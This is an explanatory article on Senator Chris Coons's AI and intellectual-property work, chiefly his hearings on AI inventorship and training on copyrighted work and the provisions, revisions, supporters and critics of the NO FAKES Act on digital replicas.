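# Senator Chris Coons on AI deepfakes, intellectual property and AI oversight

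## Who is Chris Coons, and how did patents and copyright lead him to AI?

Chris Coons is a Democratic US senator from Delaware and the lead Senate sponsor of the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would give every American a federal right over AI copies of their voice and likeness. Born in 1963, he studied chemistry and political science at Amherst College, then law and divinity at Yale. He spent eight years as an in-house lawyer at W. L. Gore & Associates, the Delaware company behind Gore-Tex. He became president of the New Castle County Council in 2001 and county executive in 2005. He has sat in the Senate since November 2010, when he won a special election for the seat Joe Biden had given up to become vice president.

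In 2023 and 2024 Coons chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on intellectual property. He lost the chair in January 2025, when Republicans took control of the Senate. He remains on the Judiciary and Foreign Relations committees, and he is the top Democrat on the Defense Appropriations Subcommittee, which writes the military's budget, according to Beinart's *Coons* (2026). His later work on whistleblowers, military AI and chip exports to China draws on those posts. In November 2026 he won another six years by defeating the Republican Michael Katz, according to WBOC's *Chris Coons wins Delaware U.S. Senate general election* (2026). Byrne (2026) called the win easy in *Sen. Coons wins easy reelection, securing another 6 years in U.S. Senate*.

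### The rights at issue, and how a bill passes

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually until 20 years after the application. In exchange, the owner must publish how the invention works. The invention must be new, useful and not obvious to a person skilled in the field.

Copyright covers expression, such as the words of a novel, a photograph or a sound recording. It does not cover facts, ideas, an artist's general style or a voice. A record label can own a recording of a singer, but nobody holds a copyright in how the singer sounds. To protect their voice, a singer has to rely on the right of publicity, a person's legal right to control the use of their name, voice or likeness. In the United States, this right comes from state laws, which vary, and some states have none.

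Federal law governs patents and copyrights, so changing the rules takes an act of Congress. When a senator introduces an intellectual property bill, the Senate sends it to the Judiciary Committee. Most bills die in committee without a vote. A bill that wins a committee vote can go to the full Senate, where passage takes a simple majority but ending debate usually takes 60 of the 100 senators. The Senate can pass a bill more quickly by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, if no senator objects. The House must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it. A bill that hasn't become law when a two-year Congress ends is dead, and its sponsors must start again. The current Congress ends in early January 2027.

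### The proposed national commission

Coons took up AI and intellectual property shortly before ChatGPT came out. On October 27, 2022, he and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican and his regular partner on these issues, wrote to the heads of the Patent and Trademark Office and the Copyright Office to ask for a national commission on AI and intellectual property. The senators gave the agencies until October 17, 2023, to set it up and asked for a report by the end of 2024 (Office of Sen. Thom Tillis, 2022).

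Kathi Vidal of the Patent Office and Shira Perlmutter of the Copyright Office replied jointly that December. The agencies went on to study the subject themselves. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) told Congress about its own AI initiative, on which it kept in touch with the Patent Office and the Federal Trade Commission. The office asked for public comments in August 2023 and got more than 10,000, according to the National Law Review's *USCO Releases Part 2 of its Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Meanwhile, Coons and Tillis had begun holding hearings.

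### May 2023: questions for Sam Altman

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley ran that year's best-known AI hearing, in a different Judiciary subcommittee from Coons's. Coons had a few minutes to question the three witnesses: Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery of IBM; and Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry. According to the U.S. Senate transcript, he began by saying that Congress had failed to regulate social media and must not be as late with generative AI, because the consequences would be greater "by orders of magnitude."

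Coons asked Altman how a company decides that a model is safe enough to release. He also asked whether constitutional AI, which gives a model a written set of principles, would prevent harmful content better than having people identify such content and training the model to avoid it. Altman first defended OpenAI's practice of releasing models in stages, so that people and institutions have time to adjust, and said the company had spent more than six months on safety work after it finished training GPT-4. When Coons steered him back to the question, Altman said it was extremely important to give models values up front, but described training on human feedback as another way of doing that. He did not say which method he thought was more effective.

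Coons raised with Montgomery the worry that AI from China would carry the values of the Chinese Communist Party, and asked her whether the European Union was right to regulate AI by level of risk. She said it was, and that regulation should target particular uses, with the strictest rules for the riskiest ones. For elections, she wanted companies to disclose what data an algorithm used and how well it performed. She also thought existing regulators could act now, but agreed when Coons cut in to say they were short of money and legal powers.

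Coons asked Marcus which international body should bring countries together on AI standards. He suggested the UN's climate science panel as a possible model, since it had given governments a shared account of the facts even where they disagreed about policy. Marcus thought the UN, UNESCO and the OECD should all have a voice but said he was not qualified to pick the right arrangement.

Altman also told other senators that day that he favored a new agency that could license the most capable models. Coons neither endorsed nor rejected the idea in his questioning.

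### June 2023: can an AI be an inventor?

On June 7 Coons chaired the first of two hearings on AI and intellectual property. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024) records that he opened by describing a new antibiotic that MIT researchers had found in days with the help of an AI model. He wanted inventions like that to stay in the United States and feared that weak patent protection would send them elsewhere.

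Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, brought a 3D-printed beverage container with a fractal surface as a prop. He said that an AI system had come up with it without anyone asking for a container, and that the British patent office had found it new, inventive and useful. Abbott had filed for patents in 18 jurisdictions on behalf of the system's creator, Stephen Thaler, naming the AI as inventor. Coons said that the US Supreme Court had ruled out non-human inventors, which was not quite right. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, made that ruling in *Thaler v. Vidal*, and the Supreme Court declined to review it, as Abbott (2023) explains in his written testimony.

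Abbott argued that the owner of an inventive machine should own its inventions because people own what their property makes, just as the owner of a 3D printer owns the cup it prints. If the law denied companies these patents, he argued, they would either avoid using AI to invent or keep the results secret. The AI would own nothing, but he would still name it as the inventor so that nobody could take credit for its work.

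The other witnesses mostly thought he was solving a problem that did not yet exist. Corey Salsberg of the drug company Novartis described an AI platform that had generated possible malaria drugs. Scientists had chosen the disease, trained the system on 20,000 compounds and started it with three known to work. They then had to recognize which results mattered and make the molecules, so Salsberg considered them the inventors. Laura Sheridan, Google's head of patent policy, took the same view of current practice. John Villasenor of UCLA added that an AI cannot sign an inventor's oath or testify in a lawsuit. He would credit the person who uses AI as an extension of their own mind.

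Rama Elluru of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, pointed to a gap in that position. If a human and an AI both contribute to the central idea, a rival could argue in court that the AI was really a co-inventor and that the patent is invalid because the law does not allow AI inventors. Her point applies even to companies that don't want to name an AI on a patent, so it is harder to dismiss than the example of Abbott's container.

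Coons pressed Abbott twice on what the United States loses by being an outlier, and asked Sheridan whether AI might soon invent without human help. He did not say whether he wanted the rule changed, but a month later Tillis said that an AI could not be an inventor and that he hoped it never would be. The Patent Office has since kept its requirement that inventors be human. Its November 2025 guidance treats AI systems as tools, much like laboratory equipment, and requires that a natural person conceive the invention.

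Coons said more about regulation in general. He had urged Congress in May to move quickly, but now worried that AI rules might favor rich, established companies and shut out start-ups. Villasenor shared this concern, and Elluru proposed addressing it by focusing rules on the uses of AI with the most serious consequences.

### The patent bills

On patent eligibility, by contrast, Coons had already made up his mind, saying in his opening statement, "We should change our patent eligibility laws." Eligibility is whether something is the kind of thing a patent can cover, a question that comes before whether it is new. The Supreme Court excludes laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas, and its rulings between 2010 and 2014 led lower courts to apply those exclusions much more often.

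AI inventions can be ineligible for patents. In the 2025 case *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, the Federal Circuit threw out patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and television broadcasts. The court reasoned that applying a standard machine-learning method to a new kind of data is still an abstract idea.

The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, which Coons sponsors with Tillis, would replace the courts' exclusions with a list in the statute. The list includes mathematical formulas on their own, processes that happen only in the human mind, and genes as they exist in the body. It also includes business processes, unless they cannot practically be performed without a machine. The owner of the scheduling patents would presumably rely on that exception, but it is far from certain that a court would agree.

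Coons has two other patent bills. The PREVAIL Act would limit challenges at the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the Patent Office that can cancel patents the office has granted. Generally, only someone facing an infringement claim could bring a challenge, and they would need stronger evidence to win than they do now. They would also have to choose between the board and the courts. The bill would also stop Congress from spending the Patent Office's fees on other things, a practice Coons told the June hearing he had "literally" gone to the Senate to end. The RESTORE Patent Rights Act, which he sponsors with the Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton, would make it easier for patent owners who win in court to get an order stopping the infringement. Since a 2006 Supreme Court ruling, they have had to persuade a judge that such an order is warranted. Under the bill, the judge would presume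 that it is unless the loser showed otherwise.

Coons also addressed the board and patent eligibility at an oversight hearing in July 2023, according to the Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *Senator Coons chairs Judiciary IP Subcommittee hearing* (2023). Of the three bills, PREVAIL has come closest to passing. The Judiciary Committee approved it 11 to 10 in November 2024, but the full Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The sponsors reintroduced all three in 2025.

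Opponents, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, say these bills would produce more bad patents and make them harder to get rid of, which would benefit firms that buy patents mainly to sue. At the June hearing, Senator Alex Padilla cited almost 80,000 AI-related patent applications published in 2020, and Sheridan said that American companies held about 70 percent of AI patents as of 2018. Both figures give the opponents some support, because they are higher than one would expect if patent law were holding the field back. Elluru replied that the harm from uncertainty shows up in inventions that companies keep as trade secrets or never pursue, which a count of applications would miss.

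Supporters of the eligibility bill add that a patent would still have to pass the tests for novelty and obviousness. That is a reasonable defense of the bill on its own, but a weaker defense of the package, because PREVAIL would make those tests harder to enforce after the Patent Office grants a patent by mistake.

### July 2023: training, fair use and Frank Sinatra's voice

Coons began the second hearing, on July 12, by playing "AI, AI," a parody of "New York, New York" with lyrics by ChatGPT, sung by a synthetic Frank Sinatra. The Office of Sen. Chris Coons (2023) said that generative AI programs had created all of it. Coons had permission from the rights holders, but he asked whether, without it, ChatGPT would have infringed the copyright in the original song and whether anyone would have violated Sinatra's rights by imitating his voice. He also asked whether the new song could have its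 own copyright.

The witnesses that day, listed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024), disagreed most sharply about training. Ben Brooks represented Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. The company had trained the model on about 2 billion images from a dataset of 5 billion. Coons asked whether it paid the rights holders. Brooks talked about the scale and diversity of the data, and later confirmed to Senator Mazie Hirono that the company had no payment arrangement for that initial training. Artists could opt out, and the company had received requests covering 160 million images.

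Karla Ortiz, an artist who helped design Marvel's Doctor Strange, told the senators that companies had taken nearly all her work without consent, credit or compensation. She wanted companies to ask first, arguing that an opt-out comes too late because they cannot remove an image's influence from a trained model, and many artists do not know that their work is in the dataset. Jeffrey Harleston of Universal Music Group also wanted consent, and pointed out that his industry already licenses millions of songs to streaming services. Dana Rao of Adobe said the company had trained its Firefly image generator on licensed stock photographs, but conceded that it took extra engineering to improve the quality.

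Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, argued that training AI models usually qualifies as fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. In his view, a model learns from its data roughly as a student does, picking up facts and patterns that copyright doesn't protect, and legal problems arise only if its output is too similar to the originals. When Senator Marsha Blackburn asked whether it mattered that AI output competes with human work, Sag said that was not the test for fair use.

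Coons took no side on fair use. He asked Rao and Brooks whether Congress should require companies to honor "do not train" labels, but did not say that it should, and he noted that the larger questions were already before the courts. Courts have ruled both ways. In February 2025, a federal judge in Delaware ruled against a company that had used a competitor's legal summaries to build its own AI research tool. That June, two judges in California found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books in training their models. But the judge in Meta's case thought that flooding the market with competing works could make training unlawful in many other cases, an argument close to the one Sag had dismissed. The judge in Anthropic's case found that fair use did not cover the pirated copies the company had kept, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. No appeals court had ruled on training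 a generative model by the end of 2025.

Whether AI output can be copyrighted has proved easier to answer. Harleston told Coons that the U.S. Copyright Office was about right to protect the human parts of a song but not the AI-generated parts. The office kept that position in the second part of its AI report in January 2025, and concluded that writing a prompt does not by itself make someone an author. Two months later, a federal appeals court ruled against Thaler again, this time over a picture, and held that a copyrighted work needs a human author.

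Copyright does not protect Sinatra's voice. Senator Amy Klobuchar said that only about half the states gave people control over their name, image and voice. Coons had suggested a federal right of publicity in his opening statement, and in the last round of questions he asked what it should let someone win in court. Sag wanted the right to cover ordinary people as well as celebrities, with court orders and compensation for actual harm. He opposed fixed damages set by statute, which he thought would attract opportunistic lawyers. Rao proposed a right against deliberate impersonation that would also cover an artist's style. Harleston wanted people to be able to sue even when nobody had made money from the fake, since a convincing recording of words an artist would never say can wreck a career. Even Brooks accepted that there was a case for legislation on the improper use of someone's likeness,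 particularly their voice.

That proposal had more support across the panel than any other that afternoon. A year later, on July 31, 2024, the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) published a study of digital replicas, which are highly realistic computer-generated copies of a real person's voice or appearance. The office concluded that the country urgently needed a federal law. Coons and his co-sponsors introduced the NO FAKES Act the same day.

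## What would the NO FAKES Act do, and who supports it?

The NO FAKES Act would create a federal property right in a person's voice and visual likeness. People could use it to sue anyone who knowingly publishes a realistic AI copy of them without permission, and to make online platforms take the copy down. Coons and his co-sponsors released a draft in October 2023 and introduced the bill in July 2024, April 2025 and May 2026. The Judiciary Committee amended the latest version, S. 4591, before approving it in June 2026. The full Senate would vote on the amended text (U.S. Senate, *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, 2026).

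### What the right covers

Everyone would have the right, whether "they're Tom Hanks or an 8th grader in Wilmington," as Coons said when he reintroduced the bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office published an announcement that day, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), which cites the case of a Baltimore high school principal. Police arrested the school's athletic director for using AI to fake a recording of the principal making racist remarks.

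The bill defines a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic voice or image that is readily identifiable as a particular person's. A real performance also counts if someone has altered it enough to change its fundamental character. The definition excludes human impressionists and obvious cartoons. It also excludes songs in an artist's general style, which Dana Rao of Adobe had wanted the law to cover. Sampling, remixing and remastering a recording stay legal if the copyright holder agrees.

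People could license the right but not sell it while alive, and creditors could not take it in a bankruptcy. An adult's license could last at most 10 years and would have to be in writing and signed, with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A minor's license would need a court's approval and could last at most 5 years, ending sooner if the minor turned 18. These limits would not apply to a license under a union contract that deals with digital replicas. Works made under a license could stay in circulation after it expired.

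When someone dies, the right passes to their heirs for 10 years. The heirs can renew it for 5 years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they show that the voice or likeness was in authorized public use during the last two years of each term. The committee made that test much easier to pass by counting an old recording or film on sale as public use.

The right would also cover people who died before the bill became law. Frank Sinatra, whose synthetic voice Coons played at the July 2023 hearing, died in 1998. His albums are still on sale, so his heirs could probably claim the right if they registered within 90 days of the law taking effect. They could then keep renewing it until 2068.

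### Who would be liable

A person would violate the act by making a replica available to the public while knowing that it is an unauthorized replica, or after deliberately avoiding finding out. Making the replica would not by itself be a violation. The person would be liable even if they made no money, as Jeffrey Harleston of Universal Music Group had requested in July 2023. Telling viewers that the replica is AI-generated would not be a defense. It is less clear whether the act would cover a scammer who phones one person in a cloned voice, since a private call may not make the replica available to the public.

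The bill also covers some tools for making replicas. A company would be liable for offering a tool if its main purpose is to copy specifically identified people without permission, if it has little other commercial use, or if the company markets it for that purpose. This would include an unlicensed app sold as a Taylor Swift voice generator, but not a general-purpose image or voice model, even if some users made fakes of Swift with it. A service that clones any voice a customer uploads would probably not be covered either, because it isn't designed to copy particular people.

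The bill exempts several kinds of speech. Replicas can appear in genuine news, public affairs and sports coverage if they are relevant to the story, and in commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. Documentaries and biographical works can use them, even with some fictionalization, as long as they don't give the false impression that the person took part. The bill also exempts fleeting or negligible uses. None of these exemptions covers sexually explicit replicas.

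Libraries, archives and nonprofit educational institutions have their own exemptions. The committee added another for a replica that resembles a real person purely by coincidence, if the person has no public recognition or their voice or likeness has no commercial value. This helps anyone who generates a fictional face or voice that happens to resemble a stranger's.

### Notices, counter-notices and the safe harbor

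Under Section 230, a federal law from 1996, websites are not liable for most of what their users post. The law has an exception for intellectual property, and the NO FAKES Act would count as an intellectual property law, so platforms could not rely on Section 230 against claims under the Act. They would instead get a safe harbor much like the one copyright law has given them since 1998.

A platform that hosts users' uploads would register an agent with the Copyright Office to receive complaints. The person depicted, or someone acting for them, would send the agent a signed notice identifying the material and its location. The notice would have to state a good-faith belief that the material is an unauthorized replica and that no exclusion applies. The platform would then have to remove the material as soon as is "technologically and practically feasible," though the bill sets no deadline in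 hours or days.

The platform must also remove copies that users upload later if they match the original's digital fingerprint, a code computed from a file that lets software recognize the file. The match has to be effectively certain, so the victim could have to send a new notice if someone edits the fake enough to change its fingerprint. Platforms otherwise have no duty to search for replicas.

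An uploader who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice. The uploader must sign it by hand in front of a notary, give an address and phone number, and accept that the complainant can sue them in federal court. They must also swear under penalty of perjury that the material is not a replica, that it is an authorized one, or that an exclusion or other defense applies. The platform may then restore the material after at least 14 days, unless the complainant has sued, but it doesn't have to. Many platforms would presumably leave the material down, since restoring it brings them no legal benefit.

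Anyone who knowingly misrepresents the facts in a notice or a counter-notice owes at least $25,000. Failing to consider the question in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation. If the uploader is anonymous, the complainant can ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify them.

### What a cloned song would cost

Suppose someone clones a singer's voice for one song and uploads it to a video-sharing site. The song earns the uploader $1,000 and costs the singer $2,000 in lost income. Under the bill, the singer could claim either those losses plus the uploader's profits, $3,000 in total, or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The fixed sum for an individual uploader is $5,000 per work, so the uploader would owe $5,000. If the song had earned $40,000, the uploader would owe $42,000.

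The platform owes nothing until it receives a valid notice, unless it has deliberately avoided receiving one. What it owes after that depends on what it does:

| Who | What happens | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|
| Uploader | Knowingly publishes the song | $5,000 |
| Platform within the safe harbor | Removes the song promptly and meets its other duties | $0 |
| Platform that has made a good-faith effort to comply | Fails to remove this song in time | $25,000 |
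| Platform that has made no such effort | 40 plays after the notice | $200,000 |
| Platform that has made no such effort | 150 or more plays after the notice | $750,000 |

The last two rows use a rate of $5,000 for each display, copy, transmission or other instance of the replica, and assume that a court would count every play. At that rate, a platform reaches the $750,000 cap after 150 plays, which a popular song could get in minutes. The cap applies to each work and limits only the fixed sum, so a singer who could prove $2 million in losses could claim the full amount.

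A court could add punitive damages for willful violations, and it would have to award reasonable attorney's fees to a singer who wins. The fees may matter more than the damages to someone with a $5,000 claim, because few lawyers would take a federal case for a share of that amount.

A platform owes only actual damages if it has registered an agent and reasonably but wrongly believes that the song is not a digital replica, perhaps because the singer sounds like a human impersonator. The bill does not give this protection to a platform that recognizes a replica but reasonably believes it is a parody.

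### State law and Tennessee's ELVIS Act

The preemption clause is narrower than supporters' talk of a single federal standard suggests. The bill would displace state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, such as songs and films. But it would preserve state replica laws that were already in place on January 2, 2025, and any state law, old or new, that deals specifically with sexually explicit or election-related replicas. The clause would mainly stop states from writing new rules for replicas in art and entertainment.

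Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which the governor signed in March 2024, is one of the laws that would survive. It added voices to an older law that protected names and likenesses. According to ArcaMax, Coons's bill takes cues from the Tennessee law and shares a provision for record labels that have contracts with artists. The Nashville Songwriters Association also says the bill emulates the ELVIS Act.

Coons's draft complicates that account because it came out five months before Tennessee passed its law and already let companies with exclusive rights to a recording artist's services sue on the artist's behalf. Liability for tools is more likely to have come from the Tennessee law. The ELVIS Act covers software whose main purpose is to copy people without authorization, and Coons did not make the suppliers of such tools directly liable until his 2025 bill.

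### The 2023 draft and the April 2024 hearing

The draft followed the release of "Heart on My Sleeve," a song that used cloned voices of Drake and The Weeknd. It got hundreds of thousands of listens within days, before streaming services removed it, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar, Tillis announce draft of bill* (2023).

Manatt's *A Federal Right of Publicity for the Age of AI?* (2023), a law firm's analysis, shows that the draft was much simpler. The right lasted a flat 70 years after death, and producing a replica without consent was itself a violation. The draft had no takedown procedure, did not preempt state law, and covered sound recordings and audiovisual works but not still photographs. It relied on lawyers and union contracts to protect people who licensed their replicas, and did not limit how long a license could last. In *Draft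 Digital Replica Bill Risks Living Performers’ Rights over AI-Generated Replacements* (2023), Jennifer Rothman warned that some of the draft's provisions undercut the goal of protecting artists from AI substitutes.

Coons chaired a hearing on the draft on April 30, 2024. The British singer FKA twigs told the subcommittee she had developed an AI version of herself, which could speak several languages in her voice and deal with fans and journalists while she made music. She wanted the law to leave decisions about such copies to the artist. Robert Kyncl of Warner Music Group asked for a property right that artists could license, free-speech exceptions no broader than the First Amendment requires, and penalties for AI companies and platforms that knowingly violated the right.

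During a contract vote in 2023, a deepfake video showed Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urging members to reject the deal he had negotiated. He asked for a time limit on licenses, so that a young actor could not sign away a digital double for life in exchange for a day's pay.

Ben Sheffner of the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big film studios, said filmmakers have legitimate uses for replicas, such as putting historical figures into a story. He wanted clear exceptions for such uses and a federal law that overrides state rules. Graham Davies, who represents music streaming services, wanted the law to target the people who make and first release a fake. Lisa Ramsey, a law professor at the University of San Diego, thought the draft was too broad to satisfy the First Amendment and asked for narrower rules aimed at particular harms, such as deception and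 sexually explicit deepfakes.

### How the bill changed

Coons introduced the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2024* (2024) that July. It included the 10-year limit on licenses that the union wanted and a preemption clause for the studios. The bill replaced the flat 70-year term after death with the renewable one and added still images, a takedown procedure and protection for general-purpose tools. Ramsey got the least of what she wanted, because it kept one broad right with a list of exceptions.

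The law professor Justin Hughes wrote that Senate Judiciary staff also negotiated outside the hearing, going through a long series of drafts with the record labels, the actors' union and the studios. Rothman (2024), in *NO FAKES Act Introduced in Senate*, considered the resulting bill a substantial improvement but still worried about its licensing terms.

Platforms had less reason to like the 2024 bill, which would have made them liable for $5,000 for every display, copy or transmission, without the present cap. A platform that ignored a notice while users played a fake song 10,000 times could have owed $50 million. Platforms would also have had to remove "all instances" of the material, and the bill didn't use a digital fingerprint to define what counted as the same material.

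Coons rewrote these provisions in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2025* (2025). Platforms would be liable only after a formal notice or a court order, unless they had deliberately avoided receiving one. The bill introduced the fingerprint rule, the $25,000 sum for platforms that make a good-faith effort, and the $750,000 cap. It dropped liability for producing a replica and raised the minimum penalty for a false notice from $5,000 to $25,000. It also limited states' freedom to pass new laws on replica-making tools, which the 2024 bill had not done. It helped rights holders by adding the subpoena and direct liability for tools built to copy specific people, but most changes favored technology companies.

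Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) explains that the May 2026 version addressed open-internet groups' objection that uploaders had no formal way to contest a removal. Under the earlier bills, an uploader had to sue the complainant within 14 days before the platform could restore the material without risk. The new version replaced that requirement with a counter-notice. The sponsors also added an exemption for libraries and educational institutions and adjusted the rules for music streaming.

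Streaming services such as Spotify get most of their catalog from commercial distributors, so a system built around user uploads did not fit them well. The new bill would hold distributors liable for knowingly supplying fakes. As written, a streaming service would generally avoid liability for such a song by removing it as soon as feasible after learning it was fake.

### The coalition

Record labels would benefit most directly, because copyright gives them little protection against a new song in an artist's cloned voice. The bill would let a label sue in its own right if it has an exclusive contract with the artist, and artists could license their voices for AI projects that the label might profit from. Universal, Warner and Sony support the bill, as does their trade group, the Recording Industry Association of America.

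The film studios were cautious about the 2023 draft because it could affect creative freedom. They now endorse a bill that exempts documentaries and biographical films, lets studios keep using replicas they have licensed, and blocks new state rules on replicas in films. For SAG-AFTRA, the bill protects performers who lack the bargaining power to refuse a bad license, and its exception for union contracts lets the union negotiate different terms.

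OpenAI backed the 2024 bill, which already protected general-purpose tools. The 2025 bill made that protection more explicit and ended liability for simply generating a replica, which further reduced the company's legal risk. YouTube announced its support in April 2025, when Coons added the cap, the fingerprint rule and liability based on notices. The timing suggests that those provisions persuaded it. They also suit YouTube better than a small competitor, because it has run automated copyright matching for years. TikTok, which has a similar interest in predictable liability for users' uploads, was also listed as a supporter by May 2026.

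*Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) also lists groups that work against sexual abuse and exploitation, including RAINN, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and Enough is Enough, which campaigns for children's safety online. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law passed in 2025, already requires platforms to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours of a valid request. The NO FAKES Act would also let victims sue for money. Parents could sue on behalf of a child, and a person who posted a sexual deepfake could not defend it as satire or commentary.

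Some of the praise in the May announcement was qualified. Spotify wrote that there was "still work to do," and Davies's streaming association called the new version a step forward but said issues remained. Neither is listed as an endorser. Meta and X, two of the largest companies that would have to handle the notices, are not listed either. The technology trade group NetChoice asked the committee to delay the bill.

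## Why has the NO FAKES Act not become law?

The full Senate has never voted on the NO FAKES Act. The Judiciary Committee approved it in June 2026, and its sponsors then tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected on September 30 and November 17. In September he argued that the bill could restrict lawful speech, an objection civil liberties groups have raised to each version since 2024. Critics also say that it would let performers sign away their likenesses and would leave companies with different rules in different states.

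### Over-removal

In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and nine other groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the free-market R Street Institute, signed a letter opposing the latest version of the bill. They warned of a "heckler's veto," in which one complaint silences a lawful speaker because the platform would rather delete a post than risk a lawsuit. EFF added that the bill does not protect a platform's judgment about what counts as satire, and that a wrong guess could leave the platform owing up to $750,000 per work.

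That figure is misleading because it applies only to platforms that have made no good-faith effort to follow the rules. The fixed sum for other platforms is $25,000. The gap between the two sums, which NetChoice objected to, mainly rewards companies for running a working complaints system.

Even liability of $25,000 gives platforms an incentive to remove lawful videos. Suppose a platform gets a complaint about a video that it is 99 percent sure is satire. Removing the video costs nothing, since the bill has no penalty for taking down lawful material. Keeping it up brings a 1 percent chance of owing $25,000, which averages $250 before legal fees. Few videos earn a platform that much. The bill protects platforms from liability for reasonable mistakes only about whether a video is a replica. Extending that protection to mistakes about whether a video is satire or news would answer much of this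 objection.

The sponsors rely instead on the $25,000 minimum penalty for false complaints. In a joint letter about the 2025 bill, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) and eight other groups replied that complainants could avoid the penalty if their belief was sincere, even if it was unreasonable. The 2026 text has the same weakness, so a politician who filed a complaint about a parody would owe nothing if they sincerely believed it was not a parody.

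Copyright complaints provide some evidence of how often people would abuse the system. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that criticized the 2026 bill after the committee vote, cites studies that found 5 to 70 percent of these complaints were false or improper. That range is too wide to support a forecast, but even a 5 percent rate would affect many lawful videos on a site as large as YouTube.

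The fingerprint rule covers only later copies of a file that someone has already reported, so some of the criticism doesn't fit the text. In another statement that June, EFF said platforms would essentially have to install filters that look for anything that might be a replica. A match doesn't show how a copy is being used, though. If a journalist reposted an identical copy of a fake to debunk it in the caption, the platform would have to remove that too.

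NetChoice also said the bill did not specify what app stores and private cloud services should do once they know about a replica. But the bill lets a company outside its definition of an online service avoid liability by removing the material as soon as feasible after learning of it.

### Satire, news and documentaries

The sponsors usually respond to free speech objections by saying that the bill expressly excludes satire, parody, news and documentaries. Critics say the exclusions are too narrow and help a speaker only after the platform has removed the material.

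*The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression*, an essay on the 2025 bill by the free-speech group FIRE, describes a hypothetical fourth-grade teacher who shows the class an AI video of Ronald Reagan explaining his Cold War strategy. The bill's exclusion for documentaries does not apply if a work gives the false impression that the person took part, so the teacher could be liable for making the video too realistic.

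The 2026 bill deals with that example by exempting accredited nonprofit schools and their employees, as long as the school isn't seeking a commercial advantage. A history enthusiast who posted the same video on YouTube would still need to qualify for the documentary exclusion. Labeling the video as AI-generated would presumably help show that nobody was misled, but it would not be a defense in itself.

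The Association of Research Libraries objected more broadly that the list of exclusions in an earlier version of the bill lacked the flexibility of fair use, according to Reason. Under fair use, a court weighs the circumstances of each case and can permit uses that Congress did not anticipate. To permit such a use under the NO FAKES Act, a court would have to fit it into a listed category or rule that the First Amendment protects it. The 2026 bill exempts libraries but keeps the fixed list for everyone else.

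Satire and commentary must also be "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest." Cato argues that the First Amendment contains no such conditions and that people will claim criticism they dislike doesn't meet them. At the committee's June meeting, Peter Welch of Vermont, a co-sponsor, said the bill was needed because of an AI attack ad against Representative Becca Balint, which he said "was not satire." A court might still protect the ad as criticism, but critics have reason to worry about political speech if a sponsor expects the bill to stop a political attack ad.

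The timing problem is harder to fix by adding exclusions. EFF wrote that the 2025 bill's exclusions would be "cold comfort" to people who can't afford to go to court. The 2026 version would still let a winning defendant recover legal fees only if the lawsuit was brought in bad faith, while a winning plaintiff would recover reasonable fees, so a satirist could win in court and still have a large legal bill.

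### The counter-notice

Authors Alliance's *NO FAKES 2025* (2025) criticized the 2025 bill for letting writers contest a removal only in court. The sponsors responded by adding the counter-notice.

Critics now say the bill asks too much of uploaders. To file a counter-notice, an uploader would have to sign by hand in front of a notary, while the person complaining could sign electronically without one. *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*, a summary by the Free Speech Coalition, an adult-industry group, notes that copyright law accepts electronic signatures on counter-notices. The bill also requires the notary to witness the signature in person, which appears to rule out notarization by video call.

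The notary requirement may be meant to stop scammers from restoring fakes under false names. That concern is real, particularly for sexual deepfakes, but the bill applies the same procedure to a teenager's parody of a pop star.

The required address and phone number are a bigger problem for anonymous critics. If the platform decides to restore the material, it must send the complainant a copy of the counter-notice. Copyright law also requires contact details, but someone who has mocked a powerful person has more reason to fear giving them than someone who has borrowed a song. Uploaders who don't file a counter-notice might still be identified. Cato points out that a complainant could get a subpoena for the uploader's identity from a court clerk, without a judge first weighing the claim or the uploader's right to speak anonymously.

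Even then, the platform could refuse to restore the material. Under copyright law, a platform that wants protection from a lawsuit by the uploader generally has to restore the material within 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant sues first. The NO FAKES Act has no equivalent incentive. The sponsors have given uploaders the formal procedure they lacked in 2025, but NetChoice is largely right to call it "unworkable" for ordinary users.

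### Signing away a likeness

The joint letter on the 2025 bill warned that people could lose control of their likenesses for up to a decade, and that some might unwittingly give up the right to make replicas of themselves. The June 2026 letter gave the examples of a background actor who signs a release on set and a person who clicks through a website's terms of service.

EFF's earlier article on the 2024 bill, republished as Techdirt's *NO FAKES* (2024), gave the sponsors some credit, accepting that a ban on selling the right outright would stop companies from pressuring people into handing over total control. The committee strengthened the licensing rules in 2026. The bill introduced that May let an adult's authorized representative sign a license, but the U.S. Senate text that came out of committee requires the adult's own signature.

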